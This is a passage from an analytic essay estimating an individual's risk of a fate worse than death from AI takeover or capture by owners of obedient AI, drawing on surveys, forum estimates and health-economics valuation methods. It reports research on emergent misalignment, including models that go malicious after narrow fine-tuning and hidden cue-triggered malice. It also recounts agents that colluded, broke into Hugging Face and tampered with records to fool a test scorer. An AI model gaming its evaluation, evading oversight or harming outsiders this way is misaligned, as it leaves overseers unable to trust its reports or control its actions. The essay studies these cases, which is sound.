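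*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda for preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems, drawing on game theory, international relations and other fields. One idea from this area of research is to give the AI that cares about people a surrogate goal, so that it responds to threats against something harmless exactly as it would to threats against people. A rival could then get what it wanted by threatening the harmless thing, and if the threat failed and the rival carried it out, nobody would suffer. Like Yudkowsky's decoy, a surrogate goal works only if the AI keeps it and others believe that it will.

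The evidence for this mechanism comes from theory and from what humans have done with hostages, since nobody has watched superintelligent AIs bargain. Even if such threats happened, living people might not be the victims. If the compassionate AI cared about all minds equally, its rival could create as many digital minds as it liked and threaten those instead. But if the compassionate AI cared especially about living people, as an AI that humans had successfully aligned probably would, they would be the better hostages. Successfully aligning one AI could therefore increase the danger to living people from another.

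### Cruelty learned in training

Something in its training might also make an AI want people to suffer. The best-known evidence is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for programming help, answered with code that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it.

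When the team then asked the model about matters unrelated to programming, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the rate of such responses at roughly 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The original team did not find the effect when the users in the examples said they wanted insecure code for educational purposes. The model therefore seemed to be learning more from the apparent ill intent behind the code than from the code itself.

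Later experiments have reproduced the effect in other models and with other data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores in four model families, including the recent Qwen3.5, after training on insecure code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%.

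Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on the bad car advice, the model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. The team also trained o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A reward contains much less information than a written example, so they suspected that the training drew on something already in the model.

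To find out what, they compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They identified ten features of that activity, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled the misalignment. They called the most important one a "toxic persona" and found it active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them. Some of the reasoning models also mentioned playing a "bad boy" or an "edgy persona" in their written reasoning.

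These experiments show that developers can unintentionally turn a helpful model malicious, even with training data that contains no explicit cruelty. They show much less about lasting goals, because most of the evidence consists of written answers to short questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A lasting goal would guide what an AI did in many situations over a long time, and the AI might resist attempts to change it. The malice in these experiments is often easy to suppress. When training on insecure code had made a model malicious, Wang and colleagues suppressed the malice with just 200 harmless examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the malice is broad but varies from question to question.

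But harmless training may hide the malice without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. The models answered plain questions almost normally, but gave malicious answers when told to use a template resembling computer code.

| Model | Misaligned answers to plain questions, with up to 90% insecure code in training | With the code template, 20% insecure code | With the code template, 90% insecure code |
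|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The same team trained models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations. The models could still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to code. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes that contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

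A developer could thus release a model that passed the usual tests and still had a malicious side. But a model that turns malicious at the mention of fishing seems to play different characters in different settings, rather than to have a settled hatred of people. An AI that briefly played a cruel character while it had real power could do terrible harm. To keep people miserable for centuries, it would have to keep playing that character as its tasks changed and through successive versions of itself, and none of these experiments tests whether it would.

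Wang and colleagues studied more realistic training, in which models learned to cheat on real coding tasks. They found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work separately on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent proves its success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

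In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conducted for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags. But the agents wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. They seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Cotra compared the agents to students who had stolen an answer key.

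Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, wrote that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, despite their efforts to tamper with records. The investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, which is better evidence of motive than behavior alone. But they spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

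The agents knew that the attack was outside their assigned task, and many joined anyway because it might help them get a passing score. This looks like indifference to the people affected rather than malice, so it is evidence against the idea that powerful AI will tend to be cruel. It is also some evidence against near misses. An AI that pursued a measure of human welfare the way these agents pursued their score might tamper with the measure, and then it would not need living people.

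The incident is less reassuring about threats. To make threats, an AI only needs to be willing to harm outsiders when that serves its purpose, even if it doesn't enjoy suffering. These agents were willing to harm a company that had nothing to do with their test. None of them held anyone captive, so we can't tell from the incident how they would have treated people in their power.

### An obedient AI with a cruel owner

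In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, cousin_it worried most about permanent rule by the owners of an obedient AI. Cousin_it thinks history gives little reason to expect such owners to be kind of their own accord.

Another reader replied that servitude loses its economic purpose once machines are better than humans at everything, because rulers would no longer need human labor. The reader admitted that this would not stop a sadist, or someone who wanted to use poor people's matter for something else. The outcome would therefore depend on whether the rich and powerful are sadistic or mostly just selfish. Selfish rulers might gladly help everyone else if it took almost nothing from them, or if it earned them the kind of credit donors get for funding a building.

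Cousin_it answered that the powerful want to feel socially dominant, regardless of the economics. Kings required their subjects to call them "Your Majesty". Machines might not satisfy this desire, because it is a desire to stand above other people. A third commenter asked how far the powerful would go in creating painful conditions just to enjoy the contrast. When machines can provide plenty for everyone, keeping others poor for that reason comes close to wanting to harm them.

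When asked what would happen to ordinary people, cousin_it suggested that rulers might make them fight wars, breed them selectively, sell them to one another or alter their minds to make them willing servants. Cousin_it had no definite scenario but expected any world where some people had absolute power over others to be dark. The reader who had raised the economic point imagined a milder outcome, in which an emperor gave everyone endless luxury and altered their minds so that they expressed gratitude for it. This reader thought such a world would not be ideal but would arguably be far better than the present one, with its death and suffering.

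In an earlier discussion, someone suggested to cousin_it that at least a few of the powerful would be altruistic enough to set up "nature preserves" where the powerless could live happily. Cousin_it agreed that humans are somewhat altruistic but said they have other urges too, and asked why most of the powerless would end up in the preserves rather than under someone less kind. Nobody answered. The answer depends partly on whether people could move. A few kind rulers might be enough for everyone if people could choose among many, but otherwise some would be stuck with the worst one.

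Dictators have often used cruelty to frighten opponents and keep allies loyal. A ruler with an army of perfectly obedient machines would have no revolt to fear, so he would have little reason to use cruelty this way, just as he would have little reason to use forced labor. But he could also face fewer limits on cruelty. Today a prisoner's suffering can end because a guard takes a bribe or refuses an order, or because the prisoner or the dictator dies. With obedient machines as guards and medicine that halts ageing, it might not end in any of these ways.

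The remaining motives would be revenge, enjoyment and a belief that the victims deserve to suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares possible future cruelty with the systematic cruelty of past dictators. Many religious people have believed that some wrongdoers deserve endless punishment, and an owner who thought this about political enemies could regard their suffering as justice without being a sadist. Whoever wins sole control of superintelligence may also be more ruthless than most powerful people, since a struggle for that much power would favor ruthlessness.

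Cruelty of this kind is aimed at particular people. A selfish ruler would have no reason to target someone they had never heard of, and that person might live comfortably while a few thousand of the ruler's enemies suffered. A ruler who hated an entire nation or religion would put far more people in danger, including many who had never opposed the ruler.

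## How likely such a fate is for one person, with and without advanced AI

A ruler who tormented a few thousand enemies, or an AI that kept a few thousand human specimens, might never touch anyone else. Someone weighing the AI gamble therefore needs the probability that they themselves would be among the victims. That is hard to guess in one go, but it splits into parts that are easier to think about:

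personal risk = chance of takeover or capture × chance of being alive afterwards × chance that this life is worse than death

*Capture* here means a few people gaining lasting control over everyone else through AI that obeys them. Each chance is conditional on the earlier events, so "being alive afterwards" is the chance of surviving if a takeover or capture happens. "Worse than death" describes the rest of the person's life as a whole, so two dreadful years followed by two good centuries would not count.

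Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of takeover or capture is 0.2, the chance of being alive afterwards is 0.3, and the chance that this life is worse than death is 0.05. The personal risk is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.3%, or about one in 330.

These figures combine takeover by a misaligned AI with capture by a ruler who has an obedient one. A misaligned AI might kill most people, but such a ruler needn't kill anyone who doesn't resist. Suppose the 0.2 consists of 0.16 for takeover, with a 15% chance of survival, and 0.04 for capture, with a 90% chance. The chance of living on in one of these worlds is still 0.06, with 0.024 from takeover and 0.036 from capture. If 5% of survivors in both cases have lives worse than death, capture contributes 0.18 percentage points of the 0.3% and takeover 0.12, although capture is only a quarter as likely. A person who fears a terrible fate more than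 death therefore has reason to worry about AI's human owners, even if they think a takeover by the AI itself is much more probable.

### How likely a takeover or capture is

Most published estimates bear on this part of the calculation. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, respondents were asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18.3%. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

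The 0.2 in the illustration is close to that average, but it's only a rough match. Only about one in ten invited researchers replied, and those at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from. The question also seems to leave out capture, in which a small group of people rules everyone else through obedient machines, because the human species would arguably still be in power.

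The risk to one person also depends on when a takeover happens. Someone with 40 years left has little to fear from a takeover in the 22nd century, unless a record of their brain has been kept. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, the even-chance date was 2098, and the survey team could not fully explain the gap. Most of the danger might fall within a 35-year-old's lifetime if the 2042 date is right, but much of it might come later if the 2098 date is.

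Some people who work on AI give higher figures and nearer dates. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of these estimates. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, thinks the chance of human extinction within ten years is more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, has put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

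All three were talking about extinction, which counts as zero for a self-interested person. Someone who adopts Irving's 50% should consider a takeover more likely and surviving it less likely, and these changes partly cancel out.

In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried to rely less on intuition by basing rough prior probabilities on sets of past events that an AI takeover or AI-caused extinction might plausibly resemble. His expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than his probability of human extinction. He calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise, and a "degree of control" isn't the probability of a complete takeover, since many worlds with partial AI control could produce the same average. Still, if the result is even roughly right, people survive in a large share of the worlds where AI holds great power.

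There is less evidence on how likely capture is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to name the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The centralization of power came second, named by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Fear of AI in the hands of a few is therefore common among experts, but the share who worry about it is not the probability that it will happen. Most of them were presumably also thinking of something far milder than permanent rule over everyone.

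### Whether surveys ask about anything worse than extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts asked researchers how good or bad it would be for humans if machines became better than people at every task. The worst available answer was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Researchers who feared that AI would keep people alive in misery could have put some probability on that answer, but the results don't separate this outcome from extinction.

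AI Impacts asked further questions to find out how much of the probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" outcomes came from extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rather than from less severe outcomes. It doesn't mention the possibility that some respondents had something more severe in mind.

Thirty-eight percent of respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance, but a somewhat larger share gave at least 10% to extinction or severe loss of power when AI Impacts asked about that directly. The difference may only reflect the wording. It could also mean that some researchers don't regard a permanent loss of human power as extremely bad, perhaps because they imagine people living comfortably under AI control. In either case, the probability of losing power is a poor guide to the probability of being miserable.

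Estimates from individuals have the same fault. AI Impacts lists probabilities that people working on AI safety have given for "very bad outcomes", and many of those people said their number was a quick guess or changed from day to day. People who follow AI also ask one another for a "p(doom)", a single probability of doom. One person may mean extinction and another mass unemployment or eternal torment, so a reader can't infer the probability of a fate worse than death from a p(doom) of 20%.

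Forecasts of deaths can also group extinction with survival in captivity. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, a sharper split than Greenblatt expects, because he thinks people would fight back rather than die passively as the AI's industry expanded. One forecast along these lines gives a combined 29% chance to extinction and to a tiny remnant of humanity surviving in a zoo. The death tolls are nearly the same, but the two outcomes are very different for someone who might be in the zoo.

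### Published guesses about fates worse than death

Very few people have published a probability for anything closer to such a fate. In *Are there cause priortizations estimates for s risks*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked for estimates of s-risks, and a commenter replied that they knew of no public ones. The commenter added that researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk consider conflict between AI systems the most worrying s-risk, but gave no probability for it.

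The most specific figure comes from another forum discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. Someone who had read that OpenAI accidentally reversed a reward in 2019 asked whether the same mistake could make a superintelligence seek the worst outcome for people. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts of AI progress, said he would previously have put the chance at about one in 3,000. He lowered this to one in 30,000 after another participant pointed out that developers would see such a system misbehaving early in training and switch it off, as OpenAI had done. He thought the new figure could be off by a factor of ten either way.

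He reasoned that the mistake had already happened once, at a major AI company, and that greater care in future would reduce the chance by perhaps a factor of ten. This is weak evidence, because we can't infer from one bug in a language model how often such bugs would survive in a superintelligence. He was also still worried that an important AI might learn faster than people expected or that the people in charge might be negligent.

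The participant who had persuaded him gave a probability below one in a million, but for a different event, in which an AI starting from scratch and trained on the reverse of the intended goal would kill everyone before anyone noticed. The estimate was not lower mostly because the participant distrusted very small probabilities in general. A third participant put the chance of a reversed goal close to zero, but thought cruelty might be nearly certain if people made AI from uploaded human brains and put them through a harsh selection process, because humans already torture one another.

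None of these numbers measures the personal risk. The figure of one in 30,000 is about ninety times smaller than 0.3%, but it covers only a reversed goal, which is less likely, according to earlier sections, than an AI that is merely wrong about people in some respects. It also excludes cruel owners and threats between AIs.

### How bad life would be for the survivors

The chance that a survivor's life is worse than death is the least certain part of the calculation. One argument that this chance is very small is that hardly any of the goals an AI could have concern people now alive, and fewer still require them to suffer. If training produced goals at random, 5% would be far too high.

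However, developers train AI on human writing to do things for humans, so an AI's goals are much more likely to involve people than randomly chosen goals would be. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt accepts that an AI might acquire wishes about humans because humans are so prominent in its training. But he thinks this is unlikely to matter much, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people alive at the time.

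He gives an 8% chance that an AI that had taken over would kill many people because it actively wanted to. He defines death broadly, so this figure includes some fates worse than death, and he adds that threats against people would probably lead to more of them. He doesn't say how much of the 8% consists of fates worse than death. If it were one percentage point, and half of all people survived a takeover, a survivor's chance of such a fate would be at most about 2%. This estimate leaves out misery from neglect, such as centuries in a bare shelter, which needs no hostile motive.

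His figures also don't apply to capture, because he leaves out AIs controlled by a human group. Existing dictatorships are some guide to that case. In 2014 a United Nations commission of inquiry estimated that North Korea held between 80,000 and 120,000 people in political prison camps, or between one in 300 and one in 200 of its population of about 25 million. Many more must have passed through the camps over the years, and life outside them was often very hard. But many prisoners badly wanted to live, and some survived and escaped.

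If a ruler with superintelligence treated the world as North Korea's government treats its people, an ordinary survivor's chance of such a fate might be around 1%, below the 5% in the illustration. If the ruler wanted to hurt only 8,000 enemies, the average chance would fall to one in a million. A known opponent, or someone from a group that powerful people hate, would need their own estimate instead of an average.

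### Why an s-risk estimate is not a personal one

Even a careful estimate of the probability of an s-risk couldn't be used directly in this calculation, because total suffering can be enormous even when only a tiny fraction of beings suffer. In a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, the unhappy ones would vastly outnumber all the people who have ever lived, but only one being in ten billion would be unhappy.

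A future could also contain an s-risk without anyone's life getting worse. A thousand planets exactly like today's Earth would have a thousand times as much suffering, much of it among wild animals, and would count as an s-risk on common definitions. Someone living on one of them would have the same chances in life as someone on Earth today.

Most of the imagined victims are future or artificial beings, and an AI that created them would have little reason to model them on anyone alive today. It could use any suitable minds for its work or experiments. There are so many possible minds that it would be very unlikely to recreate a given living person unless it deliberately copied them.

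Converting the probability of an s-risk into a personal risk therefore takes more steps. Suppose the probability of an s-risk were 5%, 1% of s-risks involved people alive today, and each of those affected one in ten living people. A person's risk from s-risks would then be 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 20,000. Their total risk would also include the risk of terrible fates too small in scale to be s-risks, such as being held in a ruler's private prison.

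Conflict between AIs may be an exception, since living people could be the preferred hostages. The share of conflict s-risks that involve living people might therefore be well above 1%.

### How wide the honest range is

The table starts from the illustration and changes one part at a time, with the last row changing all of them together.

| What changes | Low value | Personal risk | High value | Personal risk |
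|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover or capture (0.2 in the illustration) | 0.05 | 0.075% | 0.5 | 0.75% |
| Being alive afterwards (0.3) | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| That life being worse than death (0.05) | 0.001 | 0.006% | 0.3 | 1.8% |
| All of them | As above | 0.0005% | As above | 12% |

The whole range runs from one in 200,000 to about one in eight. Most of it comes from uncertainty about the chance that a survivor's life is worse than death, where the high value is 300 times the low one. Knowing for certain whether there will be a takeover, the question people argue about most, would narrow the range much less.

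Hardly anyone holds the views at the extremes of the table. People who think a takeover very likely tend to think it would kill everyone, so they rarely give high probabilities to both takeover and survival. A pessimist who put the chance of takeover at 90%, survival at 1% and misery among survivors at 5% would estimate their personal risk at 0.045%, well below the 0.3% in the illustration. Someone more hopeful about survival could easily estimate a higher risk of a fate worse than death.

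It is hard to show that any figure between about 0.01% and 2% is unreasonable. The 0.3% is a convenient choice from that range and is no better supported than the figures near it.

### Terrible fates in an ordinary life

Such fates are possible even without advanced AI. Fang and colleagues estimated in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that an American who reaches 55 has a 42% chance of developing dementia, with much of the risk coming after 85. Many people enjoy a good part of their lives with dementia, particularly in the earlier years, so it is not in itself worse than death. But some people are frightened and distressed for months or years in its late stages. The next section covers how patients themselves value such conditions.

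Severe suffering near the end of life is also common. The Lancet Commission on palliative care and pain relief (2017) estimated that 25.5 million of the 56.2 million people who died in 2015 experienced serious health-related suffering, defined as suffering that needs medical help and interferes with a person's life. In SUPPORT (1995), a large American study of seriously ill hospital patients, relatives reported that half of the conscious patients who died in hospital were in moderate or severe pain at least half the time in their last days.

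Good care can relieve much of this. The Lancet Commission found that low-income countries received about 0.1 tonnes of the roughly 300 tonnes of opioids distributed worldwide each year, although morphine is cheap. Much ordinary suffering thus continues because patients lack medicines that already exist, and people could reduce it without superintelligence.

People also do terrible things to each other. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, roughly one person in 300. About eleven million people are in prison at any time. Most of these lives are surely better than death, but some prisoners suffer torture, which nobody can count reliably because the governments responsible conceal it. The risk is much higher for a dissident in a dictatorship than for a citizen of a stable democracy, who can almost ignore it.

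A tyranny can last for decades without superintelligence. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, so some people there have lived and died without knowing any other government. But such a regime can't keep a prisoner for longer than a human lifetime.

### Comparing the two

As another illustration, suppose that one person in ten spends about the last year of life in a condition worse than death. This assumes that most dementia and most pain near death are not that bad. The ordinary risk would still be more than thirty times the 0.3% risk from AI, and it would exceed even the top of the 0.01% to 2% range for AI.

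A longer duration can offset a lower probability. In an ordinary life, a 10% chance of one terrible year means an average of 0.1 terrible years. A 0.3% chance gives the same average if the terrible condition lasts about 33 years, which is roughly what a survivor of a takeover might face without life extension. If the AI or its owner extended the survivor's life to Bostrom's 1,400 years, the average would be 4.2 terrible years, 42 times the figure for an ordinary life. Whether AI adds much to a person's expected time in misery therefore depends mostly on whether those in control would use life-extending medicine on people they treated badly.

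There is less reason to expect a large difference in intensity. Torture and untreated cancer pain may come close to the worst that a human body can feel. An AI that neglected its captives would usually cause something much milder. An AI could exceed that limit only by altering people or running copies of them, and it would need a reason to do so.

The chance of relief differs more. Someone in pain in a hospital is among people who want to help, and treatments may improve. Even a political prisoner may have a family or a foreign government trying to get them out, and the regime may fall. After a permanent takeover or capture, nobody outside would have the power to intervene, so help would come only if whoever was in control changed their mind.

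The gamble might also reduce the ordinary risk. Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well, and that its medicine and protection would then cut a person's chance of a fate worse than death from 10% to 1%. That contributes 0.8%, and the 0.3% from takeover or capture brings the total to 1.1% (leaving out ordinary illness among those who survive a takeover). A person who took the gamble would face about one-ninth of the risk they would face in an ordinary life. But they would also accept a small chance of a fate worse than death that lasts for centuries, which is impossible in an ordinary lifespan.

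The 1% figure assumes that the world stays very safe after success. This matters because a much longer life gives more time for something to go wrong. If a person had a one in 10,000 chance each year of falling into the hands of a cruel regime, the risk would be 0.4% over 40 years but about 13% over 1,400 years. To keep it at 0.4% over the longer life, the yearly chance would have to fall to about one in 350,000. Medicine can't lower that chance, so the person would have to rely on whoever governed during those centuries.

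## Measuring how much worse than death a condition is

A 0.3% chance of a fate worse than death is hard to weigh without knowing how much worse it would be. A few years in a condition slightly worse than death would barely change the case for the AI gamble, while centuries in a far worse one could outweigh everything else. Health economists have measured how bad different conditions are since the 1970s, mostly to help decide which treatments are worth paying for, and their methods give the severity ratio a precise meaning. But their figures are for illness and disability, and people who live with these conditions often judge them much less harshly than people who only imagine them.

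### When a life is worse than none

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, so they also disagree about when it is worse than having no further life. Derek Parfit sorted their answers to the first question into three groups in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

According to hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, so the rest of a person's life is worse than death if the unpleasant experiences outweigh the pleasant ones. According to desire theories, it is worse than death if it frustrates the person's desires more than it satisfies them. Someone in severe pain who badly wants to see a daughter grow up might therefore have a life worth living on a desire theory but not on hedonism. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and freedom, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, and that others, such as humiliation,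 are bad for them. On these theories, a life with none of the good things would be worse than death only if it contained some of the bad ones.

Suppose an AI kept a man in a comfortable enclosure for 1,400 years, after altering his brain so that he enjoyed every day there and wanted nothing else. A hedonist would call this an excellent life, perhaps as good as any an aligned superintelligence could have given him. An objective list theorist might object that he has no freedom, achieves nothing and has many false beliefs, and might put the value of his life near zero or below it. A desire theorist would have to ask which desires count. The man now wants to stay, but before the alteration he might have preferred to die, and he must decide whether to favor the gamble before he is altered.

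The three theories agree much more about prolonged agony. It is unpleasant, almost everyone wants it to stop, and it leaves little room for friendship or thought. A self-interested person can therefore count it as worse than death without deciding which theory is right. They would need to settle some of the philosophy to judge how good or bad it would be to live in a shelter or a zoo, or with an altered mind. These outcomes are more likely than agony if the AI is merely indifferent.

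Medical ethicists face a similar question about patients who can't recover. Fiester's *Surrogate Wars* cites a standard textbook according to which death can be in a patient's interests if either their suffering or their loss of cognitive capacity is severe enough. A hedonist could accept only the first reason. A patient with no awareness has no pleasant or unpleasant experiences, so on hedonism that patient's life is worth exactly zero.

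### The standard gamble

In the usual standard gamble, an interviewer asks someone to choose between living with an illness and having a treatment that will either restore full health or kill them at once. If they have no preference when the treatment has an 80% chance of working, living with the illness is worth 0.8 on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0.

This doesn't work for a condition worse than death, because the person would choose the treatment even if it were certain to kill them. The interviewer therefore makes death the certain option and puts the bad condition into the gamble. The gamble now has a chance q of the good state and a chance 1 − q of the bad one, and the interviewer varies q until the person is indifferent between the gamble and death. Let b be the value of the bad state. With death at 0 and the good state at 1, indifference means that

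0 = q × 1 + (1 − q) × b

and so

b = −q / (1 − q)

The good state is 1 above death and the bad state is q / (1 − q) below it, so the severity ratio k is q / (1 − q). If a person is indifferent at q = 0.5, the bad state is worth −0.5 / 0.5 = −1 and k is 1. If they are indifferent at q = 0.9, k is 9, and at q = 0.99 it is 99.

High ratios are very hard to measure in this way. Asking for a 99% chance of the good state instead of 90% may feel only slightly more cautious, but it raises k from 9 to 99, and asking for 99.9% raises it to 999. Few people have a settled view about the difference between a one-in-a-hundred risk and a one-in-a-thousand risk. If someone would accept only certainty, k has no finite value.

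The ratio also depends on the good state used for comparison. Hospital studies usually use some years of full health, but in the AI gamble the good state is the outcome of a successful launch, which is 1,400 years in Bostrom's simple model. Suppose a person compares a terrible fate with 40 good years and arrives at a k of 9. If every good year adds the same amount, the fate is as far below death as 360 good years are above it, so its k relative to 1,400 good years is only 360 / 1,400, or about 0.26. But with the 3% yearly discount described earlier, 40 expected years count as about 18 and 1,400 as about 33, so k would be 9 × 18 / 33, or about 5. A person who cares less about the distant future thus has a higher severity ratio for the same fate, because the good outcome is worth less to them.

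### Trading years instead of risks

Health economists often use a *time trade-off* instead, in which people compare lengths of life and don't have to consider probabilities. Torrance and colleagues introduced it in 1972. If someone finds seven years in full health as good as ten years with an illness, life with the illness is worth 7 / 10, or 0.7.

This question also fails for conditions worse than death, because no amount of time in good health could be as bad as time in such a condition (Devlin 2010). Researchers therefore offer a choice between dying now and living for ten years, some in full health and some in the bad condition. If six healthy years would just make up for four bad ones, each bad year cancels one and a half healthy years, and the condition is worth −6 / 4, or −1.5. The formula is the same as for the standard gamble, with shares of time in place of probabilities.

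*Protocols for TTO valuations of health states worse than dead* (Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya, 2008) describes two orders for the ten years. Torrance put the healthy years first, but some respondents might then expect to end their lives before the bad years began, so their answers would show nothing about how bad those years were. The Measurement and Valuation of Health study, a large British survey in the 1990s, put the bad years first. Respondents then had to imagine living through them to reach the healthy ones, although some may have found such a recovery hard to believe.

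The lowest possible value in the British study was −39. The study measured time in units of three months, so the most extreme respondents asked for nine years and nine months of full health to make up for three bad months, and 9.75 / 0.25 is 39. Tilling and colleagues point out that the limit would have been −9 with units of a year and about −119 with units of a month. Some people would not accept the bad condition for any length of time. Taken literally, their answer means the condition is infinitely bad, and a single such answer would make the average infinite too.

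To avoid this, researchers often rescale all the negative values to between −1 and 0. One way is to replace each value v with v / (1 − v). This turns −9 into −0.9 and −99 into −0.99, which nearly erases a difference that could decide whether the AI gamble is worth taking.

Tilling and colleagues see no obvious reason why a condition couldn't be worse than −1, since a year of extreme pain might be bad enough to cancel out two years of full health. They also cite Richardson and Hawthorne, who doubted that anyone could experience a state as bad as −1 and proposed a limit of −0.25. Of the 369 time trade-off studies in the review, 333 avoided the question by assuming that every condition was better than death, as Bostrom's model does.

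### Negative scores in EQ-5D

Many health services use a questionnaire called EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A *value set* converts the answers into a single score, where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to being dead. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses the scores to judge whether treatments are good value for money. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains that a value set comes from interviews with the public, not specifically with patients.

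The original questionnaire has three levels of severity for each question, and the current one has five. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) gives the newest UK values for the five-level version, and NICE began using them for new evaluations on 27 August 2026. The table draws on *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026), which scores health surveys of adults in England using the new values and two older sets.

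| Value set | Lowest possible score | Adults in England with scores below zero |
|---|---|---|
| UK, three levels, from the 1990s | −0.594 | 1.5% in 2014 |
| England, five levels, 2018 | −0.285 | 0.7% in 2017 |
| UK, five levels, 2026 | −0.567 | 1.2% in 2017 |

The 0.7% and the 1.2% come from the same people's answers to the same questionnaire, so more of them fall below zero in the second only because it uses a different value set. The surveys left out people in care homes and other institutions, who are often in worse health.

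ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* reports that the new values come from interviews in 2023 with 1,200 people, who each valued ten conditions. For conditions worse than death, the interviewers used a newer form of time trade-off. They asked how many healthy years alone would be just as good as ten healthy years followed by ten years in the condition. If someone would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the bad ones, the condition gets −1, the lowest value the method allows.

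If these scores applied to the AI gamble, 1,400 years in the worst EQ-5D condition would have a k of about 0.57 relative to 1,400 years of full health. Forty years in it would have a k of 0.016, and a self-interested person could almost ignore such a fate unless it were very likely. But these ratios are low partly because nobody in the interviews could express a ratio above 1 for equal lengths of time, and partly because the questionnaire covers ordinary illness.

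### Conditions people imagine

*Measuring Preferences for Health States Worse than Death* (Patrick, Starks and colleagues, 1994) reports how healthy adults and nursing home residents judged hypothetical conditions involving severe constant pain, dementia and coma, using the standard gamble, the time trade-off, ranking and a category scale. Most respondents thought severe constant pain was better than death, but they more often rated dementia and coma as equal to or worse than death. Most of the nursing home residents could not understand or complete the tasks, so the study provides less evidence about the people closest to these conditions.

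These answers make little sense if "worse than death" means containing more suffering, since a coma contains less suffering than constant pain. Respondents may have been thinking of lost dignity, the wish to be remembered as they were, or the strain on their families. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments* warns that people who call permanent unconsciousness worse than death may not literally mean that they would rather be dead.

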